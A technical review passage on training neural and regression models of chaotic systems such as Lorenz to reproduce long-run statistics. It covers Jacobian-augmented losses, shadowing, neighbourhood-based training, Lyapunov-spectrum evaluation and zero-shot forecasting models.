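A model can predict each step accurately and still have the wrong long-run behaviour. Park, Yang and Chandramoorthy (2024), in *When are dynamical systems learned from time series data statistically accurate?*, demonstrated this on the Lorenz system. They trained neural ODEs on 10,000 points along one trajectory, spaced 0.01 time units apart. The ordinary loss compared the predicted and true states one step ahead:

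‖F̂(x) − F(x)‖²

F maps a state of the true system to its state 0.01 time units later, and F̂ is the learned version of that map. On 8,000 test points, a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a fully connected network, had an average relative error below 5 per cent. Yet its long trajectory differed from almost every trajectory of the true system.

A small error in a function does not guarantee a small error in its slope. If a model adds a ripple of 0.01 sin(100x) to the true function, its values are wrong by at most 0.01, but its slope can be wrong by 1. Park and colleagues therefore added the Jacobians of the two maps to the loss:

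‖F̂(x) − F(x)‖² + λ‖DF̂(x) − DF(x)‖²

The Jacobian DF measures how a small change in the current state changes the next one, and λ sets the weight of this term. For the Lorenz system, λ was set to 500.

They also tested a ResNet, whose layers add corrections to their input, and a Fourier neural operator, which processes its input partly as a sum of waves. The table compares each model's long-run behaviour with that of the true system. The error in the Lyapunov spectrum is the Euclidean distance between the model's list of exponents and the true system's.

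| Network | Loss | Wasserstein distance | Error in average state | Error in Lyapunov spectrum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | States only | 18.97 | 15.22 | 9.70 |
| MLP | With Jacobian | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.012 |
| ResNet | States only | 1.36 | 0.78 | 10.85 |
| ResNet | With Jacobian | 0.14 | 0.06 | 0.011 |
| Fourier | States only | 10.54 | 9.43 | 22.16 |
| Fourier | With Jacobian | 1.31 | 0.97 | 0.051 |

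The MLP trained only on states had a Wasserstein distance of 18.97, which is worse than that of a model that stays at the Lorenz system's average state forever. The constant model's distance would be at most the system's standard deviation, which Schötz and Boers give as about 14.8.

The ResNet trained only on states and the Fourier network trained with Jacobians had similar Wasserstein distances, so they would have ranked about equal on a test of the distribution alone. But the ResNet's error in the Lyapunov spectrum was about 200 times as large as the Fourier network's.

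Most of the spectrum error came from the contracting exponent, whose true value is about −14.5. Training on states alone gave −4.82, and adding the Jacobian gave −14.54. The model trained on states alone shrinks a displacement only about 120-fold per time unit instead of two-million-fold. Its largest exponent was 0.87, close to the true 0.9, so checking only that exponent would not have revealed the error.

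Park and colleagues describe the fields learned with the two losses as comparably accurate, but in their own search for the best network settings, the lowest relative error for an MLP was 1.03 per cent without the Jacobian and 0.10 per cent with it. Some of the MLP's improvement may therefore come from a more accurate field. For the ResNet, adding the Jacobian about halved the lowest error, from 1.31 to 0.69 per cent, which seems unlikely to explain why the spectrum error fell about a thousandfold.

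The Jacobian also helped on other systems. The Rössler system's largest exponent is 0.067. A model trained on states alone gave 0.0008, which is barely chaotic, and adding the Jacobian raised this to 0.061. For a 127-component version of the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, the best model with the Jacobian matched more than half of the first 64 exponents to within 10 per cent, while the best model without it matched only two. The results were mixed on a four-component system, where the largest exponent was 4.38 with the Jacobian and 4.14 without it, compared with a true value of 4.00. But the two contracting exponents were almost exact with the Jacobian and far off without it.

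### Shadowing

Some models get the statistics right even though every model loses the true trajectory. Park and colleagues explain this by shadowing. The model's trajectory may stay close to a different true trajectory that starts from a slightly different state.

Suppose a model of the doubling map makes an error of at most 0.001 at every step. From the same starting number, the model can be off by more than 0.1 after seven steps. But another starting number, within 0.001 of the first, has a true trajectory that stays within 0.001 of the model's forever. We can find this number by working backwards. Each backward step halves an error, so the starting number has to change by at most 0.001 × (1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …), which is 0.001.

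The model's long-run averages must be close to the real system's if the shadowing trajectory is typical, but it may not be. Suppose the model subtracts a small ripple before dropping the whole-number part, so that x leads to 2x − 0.01 sin(200x). Each step is wrong by at most 0.01, but the slope at x = 0 is now 0 instead of 2. Any state between 0 and 0.009 therefore converges to 0, and a wandering trajectory will probably land in that interval eventually. The real system's trajectory that stays at 0 closely shadows the trapped model trajectory, but its statistics are unrepresentative of the real system. A model whose slope was within 0.5 of the true value everywhere would still stretch every small gap, so it could not trap trajectories this way.

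Park and colleagues prove that a model reproduces the physical measure approximately under three assumptions:

- The true system is uniformly hyperbolic. At every state on the attractor, each small displacement can be split into a part that grows and a part that shrinks, both at exponential rates that hold across the whole attractor.
- The model's one-step predictions and Jacobians are close to the true ones all along the model's own trajectory.
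- The true trajectories that shadow the model are typical with high probability.

They argue that small one-step errors in the state alone are not enough for this result. In the doubling map, small state errors are enough for shadowing itself, so an accurate slope may help mainly by ruling out traps.

None of these assumptions is easy to check. The Lorenz system is not uniformly hyperbolic, so the theorem does not cover the main experiment. The second assumption concerns the states the model visits, but training measures errors at recorded states. Park and colleagues also found that the third assumption seems to fail for a zigzag-shaped map on which earlier work had found atypical shadowing. The model trained with Jacobians fitted this map well but gave an exponent of 0.50 instead of 0.32.

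### When the data contain no Jacobians

Park and colleagues could calculate the true Jacobians because they simulated the data from known equations. Real recordings contain only states, so a modeller must get the same information another way.

One option is to train on longer forecasts, which test the Jacobian indirectly (see the section on error growth). When Park and colleagues trained on 50-step forecasts, covering half a time unit, the MLP's Wasserstein distance fell from 18.97 to 1.42 and the ResNet's from 1.36 to 0.51, without any Jacobians in the loss. The contracting exponent improved only to about −10, and some starting states still led to atypical trajectories. The number of steps also needed careful tuning to keep training stable.

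Neighbouring states in the data contain more direct information. If two recorded states are 0.1 apart and their successors are 0.11 apart, the system stretches that displacement by a factor of 1.1. Ko, Giraldo and Lee (2026), in *Watch your neighbors*, turn this idea into a training method for neural ODEs:

1. Choose a recorded state as a centre and find other recorded states around it. Leave out any that are closer than eight times the estimated standard deviation of the noise. Set the outer limit so that an average neighbourhood contains 5 per cent of the data.
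2. Look up where these neighbours went over the next few observations.
3. Use the learned field's first and second derivatives to predict how the displacements between the centre and its neighbours change.
4. Compare the predicted cloud of states with the recorded one, and add the difference to the usual loss on trajectories.

The inner limit matters because noise can hide a small stretch. In the example, if every measurement has noise of 0.01, the typical error in the change in separation is about 0.02, twice the actual change of 0.01. If the states start 1.0 apart and end 1.1 apart, the change is five times the typical error. But the stretch may not be uniform over that distance, so the method includes second derivatives. At 10 per cent noise, the inner limit is 0.8 standard deviations of the data, so even the closest neighbours used are far from the centre.

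Ko and colleagues compare two clouds of states using the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which assigns a similarity to every pair of states, high for close pairs and low for distant ones. The squared MMD is the average similarity within the first cloud plus that within the second, minus twice the average similarity between them. With a suitable definition of similarity, the squared MMD is zero only when the two distributions are the same.

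Ko and colleagues also prove that a model that moves every neighbourhood in the same way as the true system preserves the true invariant measure. Preserving this measure does not make the attractor stable. For example, every field in the first section's circle family preserves the uniform distribution on the circle, but when c is negative, nearby trajectories escape from the circle.

### Training on the statistics

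A modeller can also include long-run statistics in the loss. Durstewitz and colleagues report that Platt and colleagues (2023) significantly improved the long forecasts of reservoir computers by including a single Lyapunov exponent in training.

Jiang and colleagues (2023) developed two losses for neural operators, networks that predict whole fields such as a fluid flow. The first is for when the modeller knows which summary statistics matter, and it measures a Wasserstein-type distance between their values in the data and in the model's output. The second is for when the modeller doesn't know. A separate network learns features that distinguish one trajectory's long-run behaviour from another's, and the loss compares those features. Both losses also include an ordinary short-term error, because the statistics alone do not determine how the system moves from one state to the next.

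DySLIM, which Schiff and colleagues introduced in 2024, adds two comparisons to the short-term error. It runs the model for several steps from many states on the attractor, then compares the resulting states, as a group, with the data's long-run distribution and with the states the true system reached after the same number of steps.

Ko and colleagues tested their neighbourhood method against DySLIM and ordinary training on three systems, with three, four and six components. They trained every model with three random seeds, on sets of 50 trajectories of 1,000 points with noise of 1, 5 or 10 per cent. At 1 per cent noise, all three methods learned the attractor, and ordinary training was competitive on short forecasts. As noise increased, ordinary training lost accuracy faster than the other two in both short forecasts and the long-run distribution.

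The neighbourhood method had more accurate fields and Jacobians than DySLIM in every setting and gave the best Lyapunov exponents overall. DySLIM reproduced the long-run distribution slightly better. On the Lorenz system with 10 per cent noise, the other methods had large field errors near the origin, where a trajectory either stays on one wing of the attractor or crosses to the other. The neighbourhood method largely avoided these errors.

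The negative exponents are especially hard to learn because the attractor is so thin in the contracting directions that the data contain almost no displacements along them. The single recording of a circle in the first section had the same gap. Recordings of the system returning to its attractor do contain these displacements, but Park and colleagues found that adding them did not correct the statistics of models trained only on states.

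These results may be better than a user would get on real data. Ko and colleagues chose the settings of both specialised methods by checking long-run statistics against noise-free validation data, which no experimenter has. They acknowledge that users would need another way to choose the settings in practice. They also leave systems with many or unobserved components to future work.

### How far a trajectory forecast can reach

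Schötz and Boers' forecast of 36 Lyapunov times, described in the section on measuring failure, used regression instead of a neural network. Their method learns the map from one observation to the next:

1. Form every product of powers of the state's components up to a chosen degree. Three components give 165 products at degree 8 and 969 at degree 16.
2. Use ordinary least squares to predict the next state from these products.
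3. Apply the fitted formula repeatedly to make a forecast.

At high degrees, the polynomial terms become almost redundant, and solving for their coefficients in ordinary arithmetic loses many digits of precision. Schötz and Boers therefore used 512-bit numbers, which have more than 150 significant digits. In one example, they trained on 1,024 observations covering 14.5 Lyapunov times, and the forecast stayed valid for about 32 Lyapunov times. The method also works when the system's equations are not polynomials. On Thomas' attractor, whose equations contain sines, the forecast stayed valid for 38 Lyapunov times, though this took polynomials of degree 23 to 25.

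Schötz and Boers surveyed earlier work on forecasting the Lorenz system. The best result for LSTMs, a type of recurrent network, was 6 Lyapunov times, while reservoir computers and SINDy each reached 13. They doubt that gradient descent can adjust an LSTM's weights precisely enough to match a solver. The same limit probably applies to neural ODEs trained by gradient descent.

Schötz and Boers's regression matched a reference trajectory of the Lorenz system for about 36 Lyapunov times, but the reference itself followed the exact equations for only about 21.6. They generated it using RK4 with a step of about 0.001, and found that it separated from a much more accurate solver's trajectory after that time. The regression had therefore learned the RK4 solver's version of the system, including its errors. When trained on data from the more accurate solver, it again reached about 36 Lyapunov times.

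This performance is hard to achieve with real measurements, which contain noise. The number of products also rises steeply with the number of components, reaching 24,310 for nine components at degree 8. For noisy field data, a sensible expectation is one Lyapunov time, which Durstewitz and colleagues consider a good result. A system can remain predictable for longer if it has little internal noise and its starting state is measured accurately.

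Benchmarks have mostly used noise-free data. In 2023, William Gilpin compared forecasting methods on 135 simulated chaotic systems. Testing many systems reduces the risk that the result depends on one favourable example. Durstewitz and colleagues list his study among those reporting valid prediction times of several Lyapunov times on noise-free data. But Schötz and Boers argue that noise-free benchmarks like the Lorenz system are now so easy that they don't distinguish between methods.

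### Pretrained forecasting models

A pretrained forecasting model learns from a large collection of time series. Given a stretch of an unfamiliar series, called the context, it can then predict what comes next without further training. This is called a zero-shot forecast.

Durstewitz and colleagues compared 10,000-step forecasts from five models: Chronos, Chronos-2, TiRex, Panda and DynaMix. Only DynaMix reproduced the shape of the attractors and the systems' long-run behaviour. The other models' forecasts settled at a constant value or a repeating cycle.

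Some of these cycles come from context parroting, in which a model repeats part of its context. The forecast can look convincing for a while, and if the repeated stretch is long, its distribution of states may be nearly right. But a repeating forecast is not chaotic, and its largest Lyapunov exponent cannot be positive.

DynaMix has about 0.01 per cent as many parameters as Chronos and runs about 100 times faster. It was trained on data from only 34 simulated systems. Durstewitz and colleagues suggest that chaotic training data help because they contain patterns on many timescales. That cannot be the whole explanation, since Panda was also trained on simulated dynamical systems and still failed in the long run. The training objective probably matters too, since Panda was trained to make short-term predictions and DynaMix was trained to reproduce the dynamics.

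DynaMix often did better on short forecasts as well. However, members of the same research group developed it, and the long-run tests measure what its training was designed to achieve. An independent comparison would be more convincing.

The group found a similar pattern among models trained separately on each data set, which included energy use, weather, traffic and brain recordings. Models designed to reproduce dynamics matched long-run statistics clearly better than standard forecasting models did, and on some data sets their short-term forecasts were also better.

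### Choosing what to forecast

Whether to forecast a trajectory or its statistics depends on how far ahead the user needs to look. Suppose a system's Lyapunov time is two days, the starting error is 5 per cent of σ, and the user can accept an error of 40 per cent of σ. Using ln(ε/δ) from the section on measuring failure, the trajectory forecast stays within that limit for ln 8, or 2.1, Lyapunov times, which is about four days. The modeller should therefore train and test on trajectories for a decision about tomorrow, but the statistics are the only realistic target for a decision about next year.

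A forecaster can estimate how long a trajectory stays predictable by running the model from many starting states consistent with the latest measurement. If the model is sound, the trajectory is still predictable while the forecasts stay close together. Once the forecasts are as spread out as the long-run distribution, the latest measurement no longer improves the forecast.

Each test can miss a serious fault:

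| Test | Example of a fault it can miss |
|---|---|
| Valid prediction time | The forecast starts well but later settles on the wrong attractor |
| Wasserstein distance | The model moves through the right states at half speed, or repeats a long stretch of data |
| Largest Lyapunov exponent | Contraction is far too weak, as in Park and colleagues' MLP |
| Full Lyapunov spectrum | The whole attractor is in the wrong place |
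| Power spectrum | The output is random noise with the right mix of frequencies |

A model for long-run use should pass at least one test of how often the system visits each region of its state space, such as the Wasserstein distance, and one of how it moves, such as the Lyapunov spectrum. A model that passes both on one attractor may still have missed another basin of attraction, and statistics from past data will not apply if the system's parameters change.

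With real data, the true invariant measure and Lyapunov exponents are unknown. A modeller can split the record in half and calculate the Wasserstein distance between the halves. If this distance is about as large as the distance between the model and the data, the record is too short to show whether the model's statistics are wrong. If the halves differ much more than two model runs of that length do, the system's dynamics may have changed during the recording.
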